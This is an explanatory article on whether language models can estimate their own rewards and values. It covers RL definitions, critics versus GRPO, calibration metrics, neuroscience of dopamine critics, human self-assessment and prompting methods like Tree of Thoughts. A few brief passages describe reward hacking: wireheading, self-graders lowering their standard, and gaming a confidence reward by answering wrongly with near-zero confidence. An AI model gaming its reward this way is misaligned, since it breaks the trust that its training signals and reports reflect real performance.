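# Language models as judges of their own states, rewards and actions

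## What does it mean for a language model to evaluate itself?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then draws one. In self-evaluation, the model estimates how good its own output is, whether its answer is correct, or how likely it is to succeed at a task it has partly completed. Users want these estimates so they know when to trust an answer. Developers want them for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards whatever scored well.

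Classical reinforcement learning usually trains a separate component to estimate how well the system is doing. One proposal is that a general-purpose language model could make this estimate itself, much as a programmer often senses that a bug fix is going badly before running any tests. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has linked this human ability to value functions, which are defined below. To judge the proposal, we need some terms and a way to tell good self-estimates from bad ones.

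### The terms of reinforcement learning

These definitions follow OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment. The state, s, is a complete description of the situation, and an observation is the part of it the agent can see. An action, a, is what the agent does next. The policy is the rule that picks the action, usually by giving each available action a probability. Reward is the number that training is meant to increase, and the return is the total reward over a whole attempt, sometimes with later rewards given less weight.

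Three further quantities look ahead:

- The value of a state, V(s), is the return to expect from that state if the agent carries on with its current policy.
- The action value, Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and then carries on with its policy.
- The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

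V is the average of the Q values, with each action weighted by how often the policy picks it.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to a model that writes a single answer. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. Nothing in the environment is random, since the next state is just the current text with the new token added. The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete, when the model receives a single score, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

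When a model uses tools to run a search, edit a file or execute a program, the result depends on things outside the text. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training agents that use tools, therefore treats the whole output of one call to the model as a single action, and the model's input as an observation of only part of the true state. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes agents that receive partial rewards at intermediate steps as well as a reward for the finished task.

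Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, with a reward of 1 if the project's tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail. Value is then simply the probability of success. The agent can rewrite the faulty function, which leads to success 80% of the time, or patch the code that calls it, which leads to success 50% of the time. It picks each option half the time. So:

- Q(rewrite) = 0.8 and Q(patch) = 0.5
- V = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65
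- A(rewrite) = 0.8 − 0.65 = +0.15 and A(patch) = 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15

If training pushes the agent towards rewriting until it does so nine times in ten, V rises to 0.77 and the advantages become +0.03 and −0.27. The value changed because the policy changed, while the tests and the quality of each action stayed the same. This dependence on the policy makes value harder to estimate than reward.

### Critics, and training without them

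The most common way to train a language model by reinforcement learning is to let it act, score the result, and adjust the model so that actions with high scores become more likely. Raw reward is a noisy score. In the example, rewriting fails one time in five and patching works half the time, so a single attempt at each can favour the worse action. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of how well the agent would have done anyway, removes much of the noise. This doesn't bias the training because the baseline is the same for every action and the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so the baseline's effects on them cancel out on average.

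Actor-critic training learns the baseline. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second model that estimates V. The best-known version for language models is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the critic in PPO is an additional copy of the language model that outputs a predicted return at every token. After the actor writes an answer and receives a reward, training adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between its predictions and the return, and adjusts the actor according to the advantages those predictions imply. If the critic's estimate rises from 0.65 to 0.8 when the agent commits to rewriting the function, and that step brings no reward, the step's advantage is +0.15. The critic can therefore score individual steps as good or bad long before the tests run.

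Much language-model training has since dropped the critic. The turning point was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as an alternative to PPO that needs fewer training resources. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and five of eight are right, the baseline is 5/8 = 0.625. Each right answer is then 0.375 above the baseline, and each wrong one is 0.625 below it. Standard GRPO also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here about 0.48, which gives about +0.77 for right answers and −1.29 for wrong ones.

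One reason for the change is that removing the critic frees a great deal of memory. A critic is typically as large as the policy model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Yang and colleagues add that text generation makes the substitute unusually easy, because a developer can return to the same prompt and sample again as often as needed, which a robot in a physical room cannot do.

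Critics were also hard to train. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, fitted conventional critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to the value function of one fixed model, ten times at each size. The larger critics were barely more accurate than the smaller, and results varied sharply with the random seed.

The group average estimates value only at the prompt, before the model has written anything, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a solution begins with four correct steps and goes wrong at the fifth, GRPO discourages all five equally. This is a handicap for long chains of reasoning, and Yang and colleagues point to recent versions of PPO that do better there with a learned critic. Self-evaluation is appealing partly because it might restore step-by-step credit without a second model.

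### What a model can estimate about itself

The question "How am I doing?" can mean several things for an agent halfway through a bug fix, and research on self-evaluation does not always distinguish between them.

A language model agent may have to judge the current state, such as whether its last edit saved or whether the failing test is the one the user complained about. These are questions of present fact, but the answers are still uncertain because the agent sees only the files it has opened and the tool results it has received.

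A model may also estimate the reward that its finished work deserves. After the agent submits its fix, for example, it estimates whether the fix is right. An outside check, such as a hidden test suite, can determine whether it is. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes two substitutes for cases where no such check exists, a trained reward model and self-reward, in which the training signal comes from the model's own evaluation.

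Value is a forecast about unfinished work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines this for agents by requiring that the confidence stated at each step equal the probability that the whole attempt succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. The definition deliberately uses the final outcome, which has a clear meaning, rather than the correctness of the current step. A long task usually has many workable routes, so it is unclear what would make a single step "correct".

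The fourth object is the quality of a possible action, such as how likely the agent is to succeed if it rewrites the function or if it patches the caller. To choose between them, the agent only needs to rank them correctly. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, estimates of 0.95 and 0.7 are both too high but lead to the same choice.

Reward and value are the easiest pair to confuse, since both often appear as a "confidence" between 0 and 1. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates them by when the model gives the number. Before the model starts to reason, its confidence can only be about its chance of solving the problem, which is the value. Afterwards, it is about whether one particular answer is right, which is the reward. In the earlier example, where five of the eight sampled answers were right, the correct confidence before reasoning is about 0.625 on every attempt,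 including the three that will fail. After answering, it is 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

Shan and colleagues gave GPT-5 partial solutions to mathematics problems, written by a much weaker model with 8 billion parameters, and had it rate from 0 to 10 the chance that the weaker model would finish correctly. With the ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1, GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164. The error fell to 0.129 when they told GPT-5 the weaker model's size and average success rate. A critic with 8 billion parameters, trained on the weaker model's actual results, had an error of 0.051. GPT-5 was far better at mathematics than the weaker model, but estimating that model's chance of success also requires knowing how it tends to continue and how often it makes mistakes. A model needs the same knowledge about itself to forecast its own success.

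### Three ways to get an estimate

The simplest method is to prompt the model to end its answer with the probability that the answer is correct, which a program then extracts. This works with any model, including those whose internals are not public. The model can also give its evaluation in words. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had language models write out why a position was good or bad, arguing that a single number loses this information. However, a stated confidence is generated like any other text, and nothing in ordinary training forces it to match the model's actual success rate.

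A second method uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, rather than what it writes about itself. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these whether the model succeeds. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) does this for agents working with databases and code. Simpler signals, such as the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer or how often repeated samples agree, require neither a direct question to the model nor access to its activations.

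The third method is to train the model to give good estimates. Finlay and colleagues do this by adding the term 1 − (p − c)² to the reward, where p is the confidence stated after answering and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the error is squared, the expected reward is highest when p equals the true chance of being right. For the confidence stated before reasoning, they replace c with the success rate of the group of sampled answers. On one mathematics benchmark, their 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error was 52.5% lower than that of the best method that used a single confidence. They also had to keep an ordinary reward for correct answers, because a model could otherwise earn nearly the full confidence reward by answering wrongly and reporting a confidence near zero.

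This kind of training overlaps with the other two methods, since the trained estimate still has to be expressed in some form, usually words. It also depends on an outside check to supply c, unlike self-reward, which replaces that check with the model's own judgement.

### Measuring whether the estimates are any good

Three properties matter, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a model has answered ten questions, six correctly and four wrongly. The table gives three sets of confidences it might have attached to these answers.

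| Answers | Grade | Flat | Mixed | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 5–6 | right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 8–10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Calibration error | | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Wrong answers accepted at a cutoff of 0.5 | | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Of the answers given a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. The mixed confidences have zero error, because four of the five answers at 0.8 are right and two of the five at 0.4 are right. The flat confidences also have zero error, because six of the ten answers at 0.6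 are right.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Pairing each of six right answers with each of four wrong ones makes 24 pairs. Under the mixed confidences, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the lower in 2 and the same in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 17/24, or 0.71. Under the flat confidences, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

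The flat column is therefore perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the mistakes. A model can produce it by learning its average score and repeating that number every time. For this reason, Finlay and colleagues warn against relying on calibration error alone.

The inflated column has the opposite fault. Its average confidence is 0.91 against an accuracy of 0.6, yet every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test on rheumatology questions, where a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 but a calibration error of 0.331 because it was markedly overconfident. This fault is easier to repair than the first, because a developer with some graded answers can rescale the confidences or move the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 excludes every wrong answer in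 the inflated column. Rescaling can't help the flat column, where right and wrong answers have the same score.

False acceptance is judging a wrong answer to be right. It depends on both the model's confidence scores and the cutoff used to turn them into decisions. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check answers to medical questions, measures it in the natural way, by presenting only answers known to be wrong and counting how many the model accepts. This count should be reported with the number of right answers rejected, because a model that rejects everything has no false acceptances but is useless. In the table, the mixed scores lead to accepting one wrong answer out of four and rejecting two right answers out of six.

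Which property matters most depends on the job. An agent choosing between two repairs needs discrimination, but a hospital that wants to send every answer with more than a 10% risk of error to a doctor also needs calibration, because the stated risks have to match the actual error rates. Underconfidence can send too many correct answers for review. In the rheumatology test, GPT-6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, gave probabilities that were slightly too low. A cutoff of 0.9 set aside 37 answers in Spanish, of which three were wrong, and 45 in English, of which four were wrong. The model made only four errors in each language, too few to estimate its discrimination, so testing the self-knowledge of a very accurate model requires harder questions or many more of them.

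## Where does the proposal come from, and how close is the comparison with people?

The idea that a language model could sense its own progress draws on two proposals, though neither claims quite that much. In 2023 Seth Herd, a computational neuroscientist who writes about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, suggested that human preferences are largely the output of something like a critic in the brain. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever suggested that people can learn without a teacher because they have a very robust value function. Herd was describing brains, and AI systems that developers might build to work in a similar way. Sutskever wasn't sure that the usual way of training language models would produce such a value function.

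### Herd's critic in the brain

Many game-playing programs, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, use a single network with two outputs, one for choosing moves and one for estimating value. The value output can therefore draw on everything the network has learned. *Human preferences as RL critic values* (Herd, 2023) proposes that the brain works in a similar way. In this account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, serve as the actor, while the dopamine system, together with the amygdala and related areas, serves as the critic.

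In animal experiments, this critic learns to respond to simple signals, such as a light that comes on before food. Herd hypothesizes that in people it can respond to any concept the brain has learned. When someone says that they value freedom, their concept of freedom would trigger a release of dopamine, as the light does in a mouse. A programmer's preference for splitting a problem into pieces would have the same source. This would help to explain how people work towards distant rewards. They can estimate how good things look a few steps ahead, as chess players do, without thinking a plan through to its end. Herd also thinks that a separate critic would give developers a way to influence an AI's goals. In 2026 he argued that language models would benefit from human-like metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

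The best evidence for a critic in the brain comes from recordings of dopamine neurons. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, summarise the standard finding. The neurons fire more when an animal gets an unexpected reward or a cue that predicts one, and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. The signal is a reward prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. Leaving out any discount for delay, the error is

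δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value of the previous state and V(s′) is the value of the new one. Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a food pellet worth 1, and the animal can't tell when the light will come on. At the light, value jumps from about 0 to 1, so the error is +1. At the pellet, the animal receives 1 but no longer has a pellet to look forward to, so the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the pellet follows the light only half the time, the error is +0.5 at the light, then +0.5 if the pellet comes and −0.5 if it doesn't. Herd reports that dopamine release roughly fits this pattern. A critic scores the bug-fixing agent's steps with the same calculation.

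Dopamine therefore tracks whether things are going better or worse than expected, rather than how good they are overall. The size of the response also depends on recent experience. Herd notes that four pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never had more than four, but a response only about four-tenths as large in one that has recently had ten.

Most of these experiments use animals and rewards that are seconds away. For people, Herd relies on brain scans that show similar activity in response to money and to social approval. He also cites evidence that monkeys release dopamine when they are about to find out whether water is coming, even though knowing doesn't change their chance of getting it. He accepts that none of this directly shows that a critic evaluates abstract ideas or long plans, the part of the hypothesis that matters most for a language model.

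A critic that responds to ideas could reward a person just for having them, so someone could daydream about freedom all day instead of doing anything to obtain it. This would be a kind of wireheading, which means raising the measured reward by controlling the measurement instead of doing the task better. Herd answers that a critic can learn to tell imagining from planning, much as rodents learn that a blue light means the reward signalled by a red light will not come. Experience then corrects the remaining errors, because someone who daydreams about food all afternoon is still hungry in the evening. A reader of the post doubted that this would be enough and thought that only a strong link to basic survival needs could stop such a critic from rewarding daydreams.

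Another reader used heroin to argue that a person's preferences can differ from the critic's values. Heroin would strongly excite the reward system of someone who has no wish to take it, so the reader concluded that the aversion must be stored elsewhere, in the actor's habits. Herd replied that when people imagine the consequences of heroin, the critic gives addiction a very low value, which guides their decision. But he agreed that the actor controls much of everyday behaviour, so even in his theory people often act without using the critic.

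### Sutskever's value function

Sutskever made his remarks in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described a man who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a hint that emotions, which evolution built in, shape the human value function in some important way. Patel asked whether pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, might supply the same thing. Sutskever thought it could, but said this was "not 100% obvious".

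The story closely resembles a case that the neurologist Antonio Damasio made famous. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio (1994) describes a patient whose knowledge, attention, memory and language were intact, but whose daily life had become a succession of mistakes. The only significant change accompanying these mistakes was a "marked alteration of the ability to experience feelings". According to Psychiatric Times' *Antonio Damasio's Descartes' Error*, the book calls the patient Elliot, and the cause was a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain.

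Elliot is generally thought to be the patient called E.V.R. in the research literature. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) reports that E.V.R. was a successful accountant before surgeons removed his tumour. He went back to work after three months, then quit to go into business with a former colleague and lost all his savings. Several later employers fired him for lateness and disorganisation.

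Sutskever's version has the gist right but differs in the details. He guessed that a stroke or an accident caused the damage, and he described a complete loss of emotion, whereas Damasio describes impaired feeling. The nearest match for the detail about the socks is in *The extraordinary work of the neurobiologist Antonio Damasio* (Monbiot, 1996), a newspaper column about a lecture Damasio gave. It reports that patients with this kind of damage can spend hours deciding which of two doors to enter and never seem to learn from their mistakes.

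The case is a reason not to assume that fluent language and sound logic bring good judgement. It is weaker evidence that good judgement also requires emotion. E.V.R. was not unique, since Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list several other patients who behaved similarly after damage to the same area, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. But earlier researchers had found the changes in such patients broad enough to compare with psychopathy, and any of these changes could have contributed to the bad decisions. Loring and Meador also describe K.M., who lost about a third of his frontal lobes in epilepsy surgery. He became more pleasant, joined the army and managed his money without much difficulty, perhaps because the tissue his surgeon removed was already damaged and causing seizures. The case of E.V.R. also reveals little about whether he could tell how well a task was going, because his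 trouble was with choosing between options.

Sutskever's explanation of value functions was more conventional. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without playing to the end. Likewise, if a model spends a thousand steps on an approach to a mathematics problem and concludes that it is unpromising, training can immediately discourage the decision to try it. Patel mentioned that people at the Chinese company DeepSeek doubted a model could learn the value of so many possible half-finished solutions. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning". The doubts had some basis, since the conventional critics that Shan and colleagues trained barely improved with size.

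Patel also suggested that "LLM-as-a-judge", the common practice of using one language model to grade another's output, could pass for a value function. Sutskever didn't say whether he agreed. By the definitions given earlier, a judge that marks finished answers is estimating reward. It would count as a value function only if it forecast how unfinished attempts would turn out, which GPT-5 did poorly in the tests by Shan and colleagues.

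Sutskever then played down the idea, saying that a value function speeds up learning but achieves nothing that training couldn't eventually achieve without one. He thinks the more fundamental problem is that models generalise much worse than people do. He is right about the value function in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the final score defines success and a critic only reduces the number of attempts needed to learn from it. That reduction can still decide whether training is practical. If one attempt takes a week, a thousand attempts in a row take 19 years.

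Later in the interview, Sutskever gave the value function a larger role. Patel asked how a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours without anyone supplying a score. Sutskever answered that teenagers have a value function, a general sense of how well or badly they are driving, and that in people this sense is very robust except in cases such as addiction. In this example the learner's own judgement replaces the score, which is closer to self-reward than to a critic that forecasts an outside reward. The learner also gets feedback when the car stalls, lurches or drifts out of its lane, but a model writing a proof gets nothing comparable unless it has a proof checker. Sutskever said he had opinions about how to build something similar but couldn't discuss them in detail.

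### Songbirds that judge their own singing

Zebra finches are a purer example of learning from self-evaluation than drivers are. A young male learns his song by practising for weeks, without being rewarded with food when he gets it right.

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), tested whether dopamine neurons take part in this. They recorded 125 neurons in 26 adult finches. While a bird sang, a computer sometimes played a 50-millisecond burst of song-like sound over one chosen syllable, so that the bird heard what sounded like its own mistake. In 17 of the neurons, firing fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable. When the computer left the syllable alone, the same neurons fired 77% more than usual at the moment the distortion would have come. When the bird was silent, they didn't react differently to distorted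 and clean recordings, so they were not simply responding to an unpleasant noise.

A second experiment showed that the response depends on what the bird expects. The researchers distorted one syllable about 49% of the time and another about 20% of the time. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, a bird should expect 0.51 from the first and 0.80 from the second, so a clean version exceeds expectations by 0.49 and 0.20 respectively. The neurons' firing rose by 67% for clean versions of the first syllable and 22% for the second, which matches the predicted order and roughly matches the predicted ratio. The fit was poor for distorted syllables. The theory predicts a bigger drop in firing for the second syllable, but the two drops were about equal. Gadagkar and colleagues point out that dopamine responses to disappointing rewards also scale weakly with the size of the disappointment.

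Kasdin and colleagues then followed six young males as they learned to sing. They measured whether each attempt at a syllable was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than the previous 11 attempts had been. Dopamine rose after attempts that were better than the recent average and fell after worse ones. Over the next few hundred attempts, the song tended to move in the direction that had brought more dopamine. This is a correlation, but in earlier experiments on adult birds, researchers used light to activate the same dopamine connections whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird raised its pitch.

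An animal can improve a complex skill using a reward that its own brain computes. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) explains that a finch compares its song with a template, which is its goal, and with the quality it predicts from recent practice. The match to the template corresponds to reward, and the predicted quality corresponds to value.

The finch's ability is much narrower than the one the proposal would give a language model. According to *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, fewer than 15% of the neurons in this dopamine region connect to the brain's song system, and those few carry the error signals. The finch has a dedicated pathway for judging song, and these experiments give no evidence that it can use this pathway to judge anything else.

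The template also comes from outside, since a young finch memorises an adult tutor's song, typically by the age of 35 days, before most of his practice. In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) modelled how this memory could guide practice, using a simulated brain circuit that learned to cancel out the tutor's song. The activity that remained when the bird sang showed his errors, and this signal was enough to train a simple reinforcement-learning agent to copy the song. The finch can practise alone because he has already stored a good example, and he can't easily raise his score by lowering the standard. A language model that grades itself during training lacks this protection if training also changes how it grades.

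### How accurately people judge themselves

Psychologists have measured how accurately people assess themselves, mostly by correlating people's ratings of their own ability with their performance. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies, and found an average correlation of 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Self-ratings therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in performance.

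Accuracy varied widely with the kind of ability. The correlation was 0.63 for competence in a language, where mistakes are obvious and feedback is constant. It was 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as telling from a face whether someone is lying, since people rarely find out whether they guessed right. The correlation was also higher for simple tasks (0.32) than for highly complex ones (0.20). Zell and Krizan didn't test these differences formally, and the smaller ones may not mean much.

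People's ratings of themselves correlated with their performance at 0.27 when made before a task and 0.29 when made afterwards, so doing the task hardly improved their accuracy. This bears on the difference between value and reward, because the earlier ratings were forecasts and the later ones were made after people had seen how the task went. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's existing opinions of themselves affect how they experience a task, because those with a low opinion of themselves find the same task harder even when they do equally well.

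A later meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a similar correlation of 0.32. The weakest quarter of performers overestimated their standing by 37 percentile points, and the strongest quarter underestimated theirs by 20. Much of these errors follows from the low correlation alone. The weakest quarter's true average is around the 12th percentile. Even if people's estimates were unbiased and as spread out as the true scores, a correlation of 0.32 would put that group's average estimate at about the 38th percentile, about 25 points too high.

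These figures weaken Sutskever's claim less than they seem to. They measure whether people who rate themselves highly tend to do well compared with others, but not whether one person can tell their good attempts from their bad ones, which is what learning requires. For example, a driver may not know how she ranks among drivers but still notice every time she brakes too late.

The comparison is closer for confidence in individual answers, where people and language models look surprisingly alike. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews research in which both did the same task. Both tended to be overconfident, and they were about equally good at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Training improves these confidence judgments in both people and models. The underlying process may be similar too. One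 theory is that people feel sure when the possible answers that come to mind agree with each other, and agreement between repeated samples from a model is likewise a signal of its confidence.

Steyvers and Peters also write that human confidence seems to depend on a second evaluation, in which the brain reassesses the information that led to the answer, whereas a language model may not make one unless asked. A model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, from the Association for Psychological Science, concludes that models may partly be failing to express uncertainty they do register, perhaps because the people who rated their answers in training preferred confident ones.

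### What people have and what models have instead

People receive reward from their bodies throughout their lives. Damasio argues that feelings are perceptions of the state of the body, and that people use the body as a reference even for their most refined thoughts. In Herd's theory, hunger and pain keep the critic's judgments from losing touch with reality. A language model receives reward only during training, and only for tasks its developers chose.

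People also keep learning from consequences, so a driver who misjudges a corner takes the next one differently. Developers usually stop changing a model's parameters once they release it, so a bad forecast in one conversation doesn't improve the forecast in the next. The difference is smaller within a single task, because an agent can read error messages and test results and revise its forecast.

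People and animals also have the advantage of remembering their past performance. The finch compares each syllable with its recent attempts, and a student who has failed three chemistry tests has good reason to worry about the fourth. A model typically starts a task with no record of how often it has succeeded at similar ones. Developers can supply some of this information, and doing so helped GPT-5 in the tests by Shan and colleagues.

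A language model instead has an enormous amount of human evaluation in its training text, including code reviews, annotated chess games, corrected homework and forum posts in which people explain why their plans failed. No person could read that much, and it may enable a model to recognise a weak argument in a field where a person would need years of experience. But most of these evaluations are about human work, so they would contain few warnings about mistakes that models can make but people seldom do. Sutskever gives the example of a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

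People also use explicit reasoning, not just gut feeling. Some people in debates about brain-like AI argue that a person's reflective self-model, their explicit picture of who they are and what they want, can be more coherent than the value function they learned from experience. A learned value function may respond strongly to an imagined loss but hardly at all to an argument such as "projects like this usually run late, so this one probably will too", which explicit reasoning can take into account. If following such reasoning keeps turning out well, the value function may come to favor the actions it supports.

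Others reply that the same value function scores thoughts about oneself as it scores any other thought, by adding up the good and bad associations of their parts. The thought of getting up to fetch sweets gains from the sweets and loses from the effort of standing, and "I'm trying to eat less sugar" gets its score in the same way. On this account, reflective thoughts seem more consistent because people tend to reflect when they are trying to settle a conflict between their desires.

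If the first view is right, a language model might judge its prospects fairly well by reasoning about them in words, without anything like a gut feeling. Damasio's patient is a reason to doubt that reasoning alone would be enough, because he could work through the logic of an abstract problem but still made one bad decision after another.

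## How can a language model estimate the value of a state or an action?

A language model can estimate value by predicting what happens next, by rating the current situation directly, or by combining the two. Researchers first used prompts alone and later began training models for this. None of these methods needs a probe, because the estimate comes from text the model generates. How close a method comes to self-evaluation depends on whether the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) both choose and evaluate actions, and on what information comes from outside the model.

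### Imagining the future

*Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (Brooks, Walls and colleagues, 2022) uses Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to play six small games without any training on them. A program records every real move and its result, and includes a selection from that record in each prompt. To evaluate an action, Codex predicts whether the action ends the game, what reward it brings and what state follows. Codex then chooses the next action in the style of recent attempts, and repeats these steps until the simulated game ends. The program estimates the first action's value by adding up the predicted rewards, giving less weight to later ones. It does this for every available action and takes the one with the highest estimate.

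One of the games has eight positions in a row, numbered 0 to 7. The action "try goal" ends the game, with a reward of 1 at position 4 and 0 anywhere else. Suppose the agent is at position 2 and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8. If Codex simulates moving right twice and then trying the goal, the reward comes on the third step and is worth 0.8² = 0.64. If it simulates moving left once before turning back, the reward comes on the fifth step and is worth 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Trying the goal immediately is worth 0, so the agent moves right.

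The method is called in-context policy iteration because the estimates and the policy improve each other. Good moves enter the record, Codex copies them in its next imagined games, and the new estimates are then based on better play. In a game about shooting down two aliens, the agent first learned to hit one and then built on that to hit both. A version that only imitated successful games had only one or two successes by the end of training.

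The same frozen weights supply both the actions and the predictions, while real rewards enter through the record. Codex only predicts the next event and never rates a state directly, so the value estimates are as accurate as the simulation. This was hard for the models of 2022. Only the largest version of Codex learned consistently, and the smaller models learned at most the simplest game. The harder games also needed hints in the prompt, such as a comparison of the positions of a paddle and a falling ball.

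### Rating partial solutions

Simulating every possible future is impractical when a problem has many possible next steps. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead had GPT-4 rate unfinished solutions and used the ratings to decide which to continue.

Their main test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player might start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. At each step, GPT-4 proposes several equations. It then judges three times whether the numbers left by each equation can still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It decides by trying a few combinations and by rough judgement, such as that 1, 2 and 3 are too small. The program keeps the five best candidates and repeats the process.

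These ratings differ from value as defined earlier, which for GPT-4 is the chance that GPT-4 will find a solution. "Sure" means that a solution exists, so it gives the value for a perfect player. The difference matters little here, because the program uses the ratings only to choose which candidates to keep.

Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, while GPT-4 solved 4% when it simply reasoned step by step. About 60% of those step-by-step attempts could no longer succeed after the first equation, so evaluating states early could prevent many failures.

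In crosswords, GPT-4's ratings were imperfect but helped overall. When GPT-4 judged that a remaining clue was impossible to fill, the program abandoned that line of search. Without this pruning, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%. But the search without pruning also found the solutions to three puzzles that the full system missed. Yao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 mistook rare words for errors, as it did with "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum".

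GPT-4 did both jobs with the same weights. It had only the rules, a few worked examples and its existing knowledge to judge whether a partial solution was promising, so that knowledge limited how good its ratings could be.

### Learning from the next state

A situation is often easier to judge one step later. For example, a list of search results may not show whether a headset has the right features, but the product page does. Self-Taught Lookahead, the method Mendes and Ritter (2025) present in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, uses this fact to train an evaluator without telling it whether any attempt succeeded.

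Their main test was WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that matches a description. The policy was GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o, which they left unchanged. The evaluator was a separate and much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Training proceeds as follows:

1. From the current page, the policy proposes several actions.
2. The program observes the page that each action leads to. In the Game of 24, which has no website to respond, the policy's own arithmetic supplies the next state.
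3. The evaluator writes a short reason and a rating for each new page.
4. The program takes the best of these ratings as the new target for the current page.
5. The evaluator trains to produce that target from the current page alone. Before giving the number, it writes out the best action, the page it expects to see and the reason for that page's rating.

The update in step 4 is

y(s) = γ × max V(s′)

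where s is the current state, s′ is a state that one of the proposed actions leads to, V is the evaluator's present rating and γ is the discount for delay. The maximum is over the proposed actions.

Suppose the task is to buy a USB headset with a noise-cancelling microphone for less than $40, and the evaluator rates the page of search results 4 on a scale from 1 to 10. The policy proposes three products, and the evaluator rates each product's page five times. A suitable headset for $34.59 gets 8, 8, 10, 8 and 6, for an average of 8. A headset for $199.99 averages 1.6, and a microphone without headphones averages 1.2. The new target for the search results is the highest average multiplied by γ, which is 8 if γ = 1 and 7.2 if γ = 0.9. In both cases, the evaluator learns why the search results were more promising than its first rating suggested.

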